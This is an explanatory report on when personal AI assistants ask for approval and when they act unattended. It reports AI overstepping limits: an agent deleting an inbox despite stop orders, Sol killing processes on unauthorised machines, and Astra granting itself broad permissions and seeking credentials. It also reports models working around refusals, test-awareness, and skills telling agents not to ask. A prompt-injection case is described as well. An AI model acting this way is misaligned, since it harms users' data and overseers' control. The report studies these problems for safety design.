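# Human approval or autonomous operation for AI assistants with access to personal data

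## Personal AI assistants and the ways to control what they do

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that is connected to one person's accounts and data and can take actions for that person. A chatbot can draft a reply to an email, while an assistant with the right access can also find the email, send the reply and file the thread. Each of those operations is one action. These assistants reached a mass market in the second half of 2026, and their designers had to decide which actions need the user's consent. An assistant can make a mistake in seconds that takes hours to fix or can't be fixed at all, but one that asks about every action saves its user very little work.

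Meta launched its assistant, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it runs on a virtual computer in the company's cloud, where it books travel, fills out forms, sends email and negotiates, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half. Regular use is probably much lower. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from some weeks after the launch, which showed just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week.

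OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, followed on 29 September and has since reached ordinary paying ChatGPT subscribers. A Dot has its own cloud computer and looks for things to do. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, which is a rough upper limit on the number of Dots users.

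OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is open-source software that people install on their own computers. Krebs on Security (2026) says it is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life: inbox, calendar, programs, web browser and chat apps. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenClaw and its derivatives the fastest-growing open-source projects in history but does not give a number of users.

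### How an assistant acts

Each of these products is built around a language model, a program that reads and produces text. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, performs actions the model cannot, such as opening a mailbox. When a user asks for a reply to the landlord, the harness assembles a context: the user's message, the developer's instructions, notes from earlier conversations and a description of the available tools. The model reads this context and proposes a tool call, a short structured text that amounts to "search mail, sender: landlord". The harness runs the search with the user's credentials and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and proposes the next call, perhaps to open the newest message, and after that one to send an answer. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message to the user instead of another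 tool call.

Every effect on the outside world passes through the harness, so a developer can put a check between the model proposing an action and the harness executing it. The same separation lets Meta keep passwords from the model. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Muse can complete an authorised login from a credentials store without exposing the password to the model.

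What the harness can do depends on the accounts the user has connected. Read access lets the assistant see what is in an account, and write access lets it change something, such as by sending, deleting, booking or paying. Muse users can let the assistant read their email without letting it send any. Read access still carries a risk, because an inbox also receives one-time codes and password-reset links that can be used to take over other accounts. Muse ignores these, presumably for that reason. Access and permission are also separate settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that changing when ChatGPT asks for permission does not disconnect the app or revoke the access the user has already granted at the email provider.

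An AI model processes the user's request and a stranger's email in the same context. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content the assistant will read, to redirect it from the user's request. Meta's security guidance for agents lists the possible results as leaks of private data, actions forced on the user's behalf, and disruption of systems. Krebs on Security, drawing on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, describes a January 2026 attack that began with a single bug report. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had set up an AI session to sort incoming bug reports. The attacker filed one whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package, and the workflow did not check the title for hostile content. After exploiting several more flaws, the attacker got the malicious package into an official Cline update,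 which led to OpenClaw being installed on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

### Four powers inside the word "control"

Meta and OpenAI both promise that the user stays in control. Control covers four powers: starting a task, authorising each action, executing it, and interrupting it once it is under way. A product can leave some of these with the user and hand others to the assistant.

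OpenAI lets a Dot start what the company calls proactive research without a request from anyone, but limits what it can do during that research. According to the help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, the research tools can read connected sources and save private notes, but cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Neither the user nor the Dot can lift these restrictions.

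In ordinary speech, starting a task is easy to confuse with authorising an action. A person who gives an assistant a $100 budget for a coffee maker has started a search, but it is unclear whether they have also authorised a purchase. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* advises users to say explicitly that they have not.

The assistant normally carries out the task, but the user can take over. Muse's users can watch its browser and take control at any point. People tend to think last about the power to interrupt an assistant. RTTNews reports that OpenAI is adding an activity view from which users can stop a Dot's tasks. How useful a stop button is depends on how fast the assistant works, whether the user is watching, and whether the user can reach the button.

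### One request under six arrangements

Suppose a user with 1,200 messages in their inbox types "clear my inbox and reply to the landlord". The landlord has asked whether the user will renew the lease for another year. The request does not specify whether to archive or delete the messages, or whether the user wants to renew.

**Per-action approval.** The assistant stops before each action and proceeds only if the user says yes. For the old mail, this would literally mean 1,200 questions. A workable product would bundle them, but then one yes would cover hundreds of messages the user has not looked at. Approval works much better for the message to the landlord, because the user sees the recipient and the wording and can stop a wrong answer before it is sent. Bengio and colleagues describe a framework by the software company LangChain that lets the person edit each tool call as well as approve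 or reject it. Products differ on whether reading data requires approval. ChatGPT's strictest setting, "Always ask", does require it. Frequent requests wear down the user's attention, an effect known as approval fatigue.

**Approval of a plan.** The assistant first looks through the mailbox, then proposes a plan, such as archiving newsletters older than a month, deleting expired offers and telling the landlord that the user will renew the lease. The user approves the whole plan at once. This lets the user see that "clear" includes deleting before anything is deleted, and correct the reply about the lease before it is sent. But the plan describes messages by category, so it does not show that the assistant has mistaken a tax letter for an expired offer. And if the landlord writes again an hour later to raise the rent, the approved reply no longer fits.

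A **standing permission** is a rule the user sets in advance to allow, forbid or require asking about a whole class of actions. If the user allows archiving, forbids deleting and requires the assistant to ask before sending, it archives 1,200 messages without asking and checks with the user only once, before sending the message to the landlord. The ambiguity in "clear" is now harmless because the assistant can't delete anything. Muse lets users decide for many tasks whether it may proceed without asking and for how long, but purchases need approval every time. OpenAI offers up to four settings: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". Under "Allow low-risk actions", someone or something still has to judge which actions are low-risk.

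**Automated review.** A second AI system decides whether a proposed action runs, is blocked or goes to the user. Muse has such a reviewer, called Sentinel. In the example, a reviewer would probably allow the archiving and block a call to permanently delete all 1,200 messages. The reply to the landlord is harder to judge. It matches the user's request, but there may be no record of whether the user wants another year in the flat. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no model, however capable, can supply missing information of this kind. The reviewer lacks this fact just as the assistant does, so it helps only if it notices the gap and refers the question to the user.

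**Supervision with interruption.** The assistant acts immediately while the user watches and can stop it. If it starts deleting messages, the user may stop it after 300, which are probably still in the trash folder. But if it started by replying to the landlord, that reply has already been sent. OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, had a similar "watch mode" that required users to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email.

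In **unattended operation**, the assistant acts without anyone reviewing its actions before they take effect. For example, a user might wake up to find that the assistant has archived all their email and renewed their lease for another year. A complete log, which Muse keeps, would help the user restore an archived message but not get out of the lease.

These arrangements overlap. An assistant can archive unattended because the user gave it standing permission or because a reviewer let the action pass. Products also combine them. When Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026, 15 had approval at run time, 16 let users limit the agent's scope (which folders or services it may touch) and 14 let them write rules. None automatically checked each action against the user's original request. Muse and Dots, released five months later, both have a separate check on what the assistant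 is about to do, but it may not compare the action with the request. Meta says Muse's check compares the action with the permissions the user has granted.

### Two scales of autonomy

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for dividing control between a human and a computer, in an MIT report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version usually reprinted, the computer offers no help at level 1. It lists the options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts by itself. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

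In 2025, K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale for AI agents based on the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the work at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences and expertise at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can put a very capable model at level 1.

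Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale measures who makes a given decision and what the human learns of it, while Feng and colleagues' newer scale measures how involved the user is in the work as a whole. Approval is at the midpoint of the older scale but near the top of the newer one, because a person who only approves has given up most of the work. On the older scale, per-action approval corresponds to level 5, supervision with interruption is around levels 6 and 7, and unattended operation can be anywhere from level 7 upwards, depending on what the assistant reports.

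Neither scale has an obvious level for automated review, since both describe one person and one machine. Standing permissions are also hard to place, because they put archiving and sending at different levels within the same assistant. A single number for a whole product therefore leaves out much of what its user would want to know.

### An instruction to ask and a gate that enforces asking

Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her email in February 2026 and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox in bulk. She sent messages from her phone ordering it to stop, and it carried on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote, in a thread that Krebs on Security quotes. (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* has the agent deleting files from her Mac. Yue's own words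 are about the inbox.)

Yue's requirement that the assistant get approval for each action was only a sentence in the model's context, which influences the next tool call without determining it. The model may misread such a sentence or weigh it against other text, and the sentence can be lost when the software condenses a long context to make room. With a gate, the harness holds back any call to the delete tool until the user presses a button, whatever the model produces in the meantime. Whatever went wrong in Yue's case, no gate stopped the deletions. Her orders to stop also failed, partly because they too were just messages to the model, and she had to stop it at the computer itself.

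Wang and colleagues argue that rules users write in plain language, such as the instruction files of coding agents, are enforced only by the agent's own compliance, which they consider no better than asking it to promise to behave. A single product can combine such rules with controls that don't depend on the agent's compliance. According to Tom's Guide, a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet requires the user's approval and a biometric check, which no text in the agent's context can satisfy. A Dot can also make approved purchases with cards that the user has saved on shops' own websites, and for those the magazine recommends a written rule. OpenAI runs a separate check before a Dot acts, so such a rule may be backed by more than the model's compliance, but this is hard to tell from the outside.

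### Add-on skills that change when an agent asks

If the requirement to ask the user is only text in the agent's context, anyone who can add text there can change it, including people who mean no harm. Many agents load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions built around a file named SKILL.md. The agent reads a short description of every installed skill and loads a skill's full text when it is relevant to a task. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for lines that reduce human control over the agent. Examples include "Proceed without asking the user" and instructions to add a flag that suppresses a program's confirmation prompt.

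They retrieved candidate lines with 36 search patterns, labelled 2,097 of them by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. About 88,000 skills, or about 6%, contained at least one line that loosens oversight. Lines that tighten oversight were more common, appearing in 16.9% of skills. In the hand-labelled sample, 70% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally, rather than only in cases such as automated tests.

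The true share is probably higher, since Sanko and Tian estimate that their search patterns found only about a third of all loosening lines, though that estimate is very uncertain. But many of these lines are mild. A third of them concern permission flags, often just a "yes" passed to a package installer, and the study also counts "don't stop at the first failure" as loosening. The study measured what skills contain and did not test whether agents obey. Still, the lines are more common in skills where a mistake would do more harm. With the amount of oversight language held equal, skills that run shell commands, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one.

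When a line in a skill determines whether the assistant asks before acting, somebody the user has never met has made that decision. The skill's author writes the line for their own convenience, other people copy the file, and the line then applies to mailboxes and machines the author knows nothing about. Most copies are verbatim. Among edited copies, 93% left the oversight lines unchanged, and 960 distinct lines made up half of all occurrences of lines that loosen oversight. An approval gate in the harness gives some protection because a skill cannot delete it, but a skill can still get the agent to bypass it, for instance with an instruction to run a command with a "force" option.

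Tools that screen skills for danger give users little help. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source scanners, from Cisco and NVIDIA, on 400 labelled lines. The better one caught 46% of the lines that loosen oversight. Most of the lines it flagged did not loosen oversight, and some required the agent to ask for approval. Both scanners use GPT-5.4 for their AI analysis, but they prompt it to look for malware. When the researchers asked it about oversight instead, it caught 61% of the loosening lines, and 71% of its flags were right.

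## What unattended operation gains and what it does to predictability

People write "proceed without asking the user" into skills because an assistant makes no progress while it waits for an answer. Unattended operation can finish work without the user's attention, which is what usefulness means here. Attention includes time spent reading approval requests, watching the assistant, checking its results and repairing its mistakes. An assistant that sorts 1,200 messages in three minutes hasn't saved its user any time if the user then spends the evening looking for a tax letter.

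The usual worry about unattended operation is that it reduces predictability, meaning how well the user can foresee what the assistant will do with a given request.

### Predictability, capability, consistency and safety

Predictability differs from capability, consistency and safety because it depends on the user as well as the assistant. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may know its habits well, while someone who installed it this morning finds it baffling. Capability is whether an assistant can do a task at all, consistency is whether it does the same thing when given the same task again, and safety is how much harm follows when it goes wrong.

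Suppose an assistant reads every date in the American order. If a British user asks it to book a flight for 4/3, meaning 4 March, it will buy a non-refundable ticket for 3 April, and it will make the same mistake every time. The assistant is predictable but still harmful. Its predictability does help, because after one wasted ticket the user can anticipate the mistake and write out the month.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to renew their phone insurance. The assistant finds in the user's bank documents that their current account already includes phone cover, so it lets the old policy lapse. If it has read the terms correctly, this is better than what the user asked for, but the user did not expect it. A less capable assistant would have renewed the policy, so greater capability can make an assistant less predictable. The user also has to read the bank's terms to check whether the assistant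 was right, which takes some of the attention the assistant was supposed to save.

Consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for predictability. An assistant that words each refusal of an invitation differently is inconsistent, but its user can still predict a polite refusal. An assistant that unsubscribes from every newsletter it archives is consistent, but it will surprise each new user the first time it does so.

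### Why loose requests are both valuable and risky

There is roughly one correct way to carry out "Archive everything from this sender older than 30 days", but the user has already done most of the thinking. "Sort out my inbox" leaves that thinking to the assistant. Delegating it is the reason to have an assistant, but any decision the user hands over may be one they didn't foresee.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

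Leaving out one instruction can greatly change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model behind Dots, includes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

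OpenAI's own tests of Dots support the same conclusion. In 49 test episodes, something changed partway through a task, such as the user withdrawing a permission. The Dot adapted correctly in all 17 episodes where the permission change was explicit. The four episodes that OpenAI's graders flagged all involved some ambiguity about what the Dot was allowed to do.

A user can close gaps by writing longer instructions, but only the gaps they think of, and writing the instructions also takes attention.

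### What people gain by letting agents run

Most of the evidence on usefulness comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public programming interface. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, where the agent never stops for permission. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

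Anthropic infers that experienced users switch from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in. This is plausible, but both figures are correlations with experience. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so new users started that way regardless of preference. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who never came to trust the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

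Most of this autonomy is still brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew quickly, though, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff got more done with less attention, but the product also improved during those months, so these figures don't show that fewer interventions caused the success.

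Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 actions taken through the programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure is less reassuring for a personal assistant, because nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where most steps are easy to undo, whereas sending messages and buying things are a large part of a personal assistant's job. Even at 0.8%, an assistant that takes 200 actions a day would do something irreversible about 11 times a week.

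In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, its form of automated review, the default for most Claude Code subscribers. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Some of this increase follows directly from the design, because approval prompts are themselves interruptions and auto mode removes most of them. The coding tool Cursor has a similar mode, in which only about 7% of chats are interrupted.

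The figure for output is much smaller. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of auto mode at companies that adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. Auto mode was still optional when Anthropic published this, so the people who chose it may have been more productive anyway. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their value. If both figures are roughly right, though, waiting for approval was not the main limit on these programmers' output, because cutting interruptions so sharply raised it by only a quarter.

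Unattended operation also looks better in coding than it would in personal assistance. A pull request is a request for approval, so someone can test and read the change before it goes live, whereas an email to the landlord has no review stage. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whom Vorwerck interviewed, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. His team gives overnight agents tasks with a measurable score so that the agents can measure their progress.

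The same engineer goes back to manual review when Claude comments on his colleagues' code. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Vorwerck presumably chose satisfied customers, so the exceptions they make are more informative than their praise. Even they still approve each communication with other people themselves, and such communication is much of what a personal assistant does.

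### How reliable agents are when nobody corrects them

An unattended assistant has no one to catch a bad run, so it matters how much its behaviour varies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

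They score consistency of outcome separately from success. An agent that succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² for that task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times, such as an assistant that always books the wrong date. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36.

All models, including the newest, scored low on consistency. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The order can matter a lot for a personal assistant, which might save an attachment before deleting the thread in one run but delete the thread first in another. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. Many models also did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the request, although most coped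 well with tools that failed.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly than this report does. They asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was that it had succeeded, and compared the answers with the results. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate much better than older models' does, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures. Good confidence estimates would help a user decide which finished tasks to check, but not foresee what the assistant is about to do, especially since the agents gave them only at the end.

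Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately from their overall average because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how severe the violations are. With their severity weights, an agent that does something terrible in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that does something minor in 4%. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were mild. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review article, similarly describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. For systems that act on the outside world, it adds two measures, recoverability and governability.

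Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. They tested only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and the most recent models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. They conclude that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system.

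### GPT-5.6 Sol went further than its users intended

An assistant can surprise its user by behaving inconsistently or by overreaching, which means taking an action the user's request didn't authorise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the company's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5, the model it replaced.

OpenAI took past coding conversations from its own staff and had each model continue them from a set point, using simulated tools. An AI monitor graded the severity of the result from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. This measures unpredictability almost directly, but only the harmful kind. In one case from internal use, a user authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines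 5, 6 and 7 without asking and killed the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work.

OpenAI attributes Sol's overreach to its eagerness to finish and its tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings made the overreach worse. That persistence presumably also helps Sol finish hard tasks unattended, so some of its usefulness and some of its overreach may have the same cause.

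The absolute rate was low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest rate in OpenAI's chart at about a quarter of a percent of coding tasks. At that rate, someone who delegates ten tasks a day would have one serious unwelcome surprise about every 40 days. The rate for personal tasks may be higher or lower, since OpenAI warns that results from its internal coding traffic don't directly measure safety elsewhere.

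The next model, GPT-6 Astra, reversed the trend. When OpenAI ran 54,218 internal coding tasks through both models, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol received 73. Milder flags fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra. In a separate OpenAI test with very difficult or impossible tasks, Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

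Astra still overreaches. In one flagged case, a user asked it to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the fixes under certain conditions. Without asking first, Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off per-action approval. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching out credentials. In tests of Dots, the share of runs with a moderate breach of scope rose from 8.6% with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten.

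It is also unclear how far to trust the improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness did not shrink the gap between them, which counts in Astra's favour. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness of testing in 41% to 51% of its own samples and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those samples were not strong evidence either way. Overreach probably depends heavily on how a developer trains a model and does not simply rise or fall with capability.

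### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building any fully autonomous agent, which it defines as a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. This category is narrower than unattended operation. A Dot that does read-only research overnight is unattended, but it is not fully autonomous because OpenAI has fixed what it can do.

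"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" treats autonomy as control that people have given up. On its scale, the model in the simplest system only produces text. Further up, the model picks which of the developer's functions to run, and when. At the top it writes new functions, so people no longer decide even what is possible. One reply is that people can give up control over one thing and keep it over another. Coding agents write and run new code every day, but many do so inside a sealed-off environment that limits what the code can reach. The scale counts such an agent as fully autonomous, but the paper also describes full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude it.

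Their second premise is that risk rises as people give up control. Mitchell and colleagues go through 14 values, including privacy, security and accuracy, and give most weight to safety. Actions that are harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful, and human-made safeguards only cover what people thought of in advance. This is convincing if nothing replaces the human control, but in practice something often does. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and the sample contains only flagged sessions, so this doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, but it does count against the idea that less human approval always means more risk.

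Mitchell and colleagues then argue that full autonomy has no clear benefit that would offset the risk. They accept that *some* autonomy makes agents more helpful and efficient, but say a semi-autonomous agent can provide this. Defenders of full autonomy hope it would help us understand human intelligence, make up for human error or solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a system with general human-level abilities should stay under some human control. Later results from coding mostly fit their argument. The agents that worked through the night at Nuro did so under an automated reviewer, and engineers had also forbidden the most dangerous commands outright.

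Finally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that human judgment catches errors machines miss. In their example, from 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. But those people had independent information and knew what was at stake, while a user tapping "approve" on a phone often has only the assistant's description of the action it proposes.

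The argument is strongest against agents with no fixed limits. It doesn't help much in deciding whether an assistant should ask before archiving a newsletter, because the assistant is semi-autonomous either way.

### Does approval make an assistant more predictable?

Requiring approval for individual actions doesn't change what the assistant does before it asks. If it drafts an email to the user's former employer for no apparent reason, the user is as surprised as they would have been without the approval step. Users who read the draft can stop the email, which makes the assistant's effects more predictable, but they still can't foresee what it will ask to do next.

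A refusal can also lead to unexpected behavior, because the assistant may look for another way to finish the task. OpenAI tested this by starting models just after an automated reviewer had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command. In another test, models met a warning such as an "access denied" message, and Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs. Astra never tried to get past the reviewer, but it tried to get around the warnings in 19% of runs.

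Telling a model when to ask the user for approval changes its behaviour. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask. The table shows how often the tasks ended in an unintended outcome.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
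| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half and helped most with purchases. Better training helped even more, as Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it. The policy did not lower Astra's rate of exfiltration, perhaps because a model that fails to recognise a leak won't ask for permission. A written policy, like Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, also can't make the model wait for an answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

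Approval does more for predictability when it comes before the work begins. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Rejecting a plan gives the user a chance to say what they want, and the assistant then works from a more specific request. Clarifying questions do the same. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval for an action.

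Users may also learn what to expect from an assistant by approving each action. Someone who has approved a few hundred actions has seen how the assistant interprets many different requests, which may be part of why experienced users feel able to stop approving. But they have learned how one particular model behaves. If the developer replaces it with another, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 and then with Sol, the user may be giving full auto-approval to an assistant whose behavior they no longer know.

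## When an assistant should act, ask or hold back

For each possible action, an assistant or the software around it must decide whether to act, ask the user first, or hold back. Researchers were studying this choice long before language models could read email.

### From confidence to expected value

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, built software agents that learned to handle email and calendars by watching their users. In a 1994 article, quoted in Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents*, she objected that ordinary software "requires the user to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events". Her agents compared each new situation with the ones in their memory, picked the action the user had taken in the most similar cases, and calculated a confidence level for it. The user set two thresholds, "tell-me" and the higher "do-it". The agent acted if its confidence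 was above "do-it", suggested the action and waited if it was between the two, and did nothing if it was below "tell-me".

Confidence alone can't determine whether an assistant should act, though. Being 95% sure is plenty for archiving a newsletter but not nearly enough for paying a stranger. A user could set different thresholds for different actions, but would still need a way to choose them.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived the thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing from how good or bad each outcome would be for the user. He worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, an add-on that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Each of the three options has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't. Its expected value is the average of the two,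 weighted by that probability. Asking is usually worse than acting when the user wants the service, because it adds a step, but better than acting when they don't. So doing nothing tends to be best at low probabilities, asking at middling ones and acting at high ones.

Suppose the right choice scores 1, the wrong choice scores 0 and asking scores 0.8 either way. LookOut should then ask whenever the probability is between 20% and 80%. If the user is busy and asking scores only 0.6, that range shrinks to 40% to 60%. If asking scores less than 0.5, it is never the best option. Horvitz also made LookOut wait before offering help, because his data showed that people wanted more time with longer messages.

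LookOut also handled doubt by doing less. If it could not work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A personal assistant does something similar when it saves a reply as a draft instead of sending it.

### A model with an approver who misses things

Horvitz gives asking a fixed value, which says nothing about how good the user's answer is. For LookOut this hardly mattered, since people know whether they want to see their calendar. A personal assistant may ask its user to approve a payment to an account number they have never seen before. A simple model can take this into account with five quantities:

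- *p* is the chance that the user wants the action.
- *B* is the benefit if they do.
- *L* is the loss if the assistant takes the action and they don't.
- *c* is the cost of asking, mostly the user's time and attention.
- *d* is the approver's catch rate, the share of unwanted actions they stop.

Holding back is worth zero. Acting is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If the user approves every action they want, asking is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*, because only the unwanted actions that slip past the user cause a loss. Subtracting one from the other shows that asking beats acting when

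(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*.

The left side is the average loss that the user's answer prevents. *B* cancels out on the assumption that wanted actions happen whether or not the assistant asks. In practice, a request can sit unanswered until an offer expires. If that happens to a tenth of wanted actions, asking reduces the expected benefit by a further *pB*/10.

Suppose an assistant is about to buy a non-refundable $200 train ticket that the user is 99% likely to want. A 1% chance of wasting $200 is an average loss of $2. Reading an approval request takes 30 seconds, which is worth 20 cents to someone who values their time at $24 an hour. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the user catches more than 10% of unwanted purchases. A user who catches 60% avoids an average loss of $1.20, so asking is clearly worth it, but one who catches 5% avoids only 10 cents.

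Now suppose the assistant is about to send a $100,000 house deposit to an account named in an email. Everything else stays the same, including the 1% chance that something is wrong.

| Action | Catch rate | Act | Ask | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 ticket | 60% | **$2.95** | **$3.95** | $0 |
| $200 ticket | 5% | **$2.95** | $2.85 | $0 |
| $100,000 deposit | 60% | −$995.05 | −$395.25 | **$0** |

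For the deposit, asking is about $600 better than acting and still a terrible idea, because the user misses 40% of the bad transfers and all they stand to gain is $5 worth of convenience. The catch rate would have to exceed 99.5% before asking beat holding back. (Counting holding back as zero flatters it somewhat. If the user then makes the same transfer by hand with no more care, the money is just as lost.)

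At the other extreme, asking can't be the best option when *B* is smaller than *c*. If filing a message saves the user two cents' worth of effort and a question about it costs 20 cents, the assistant should either file the message or leave it where it is, without asking.

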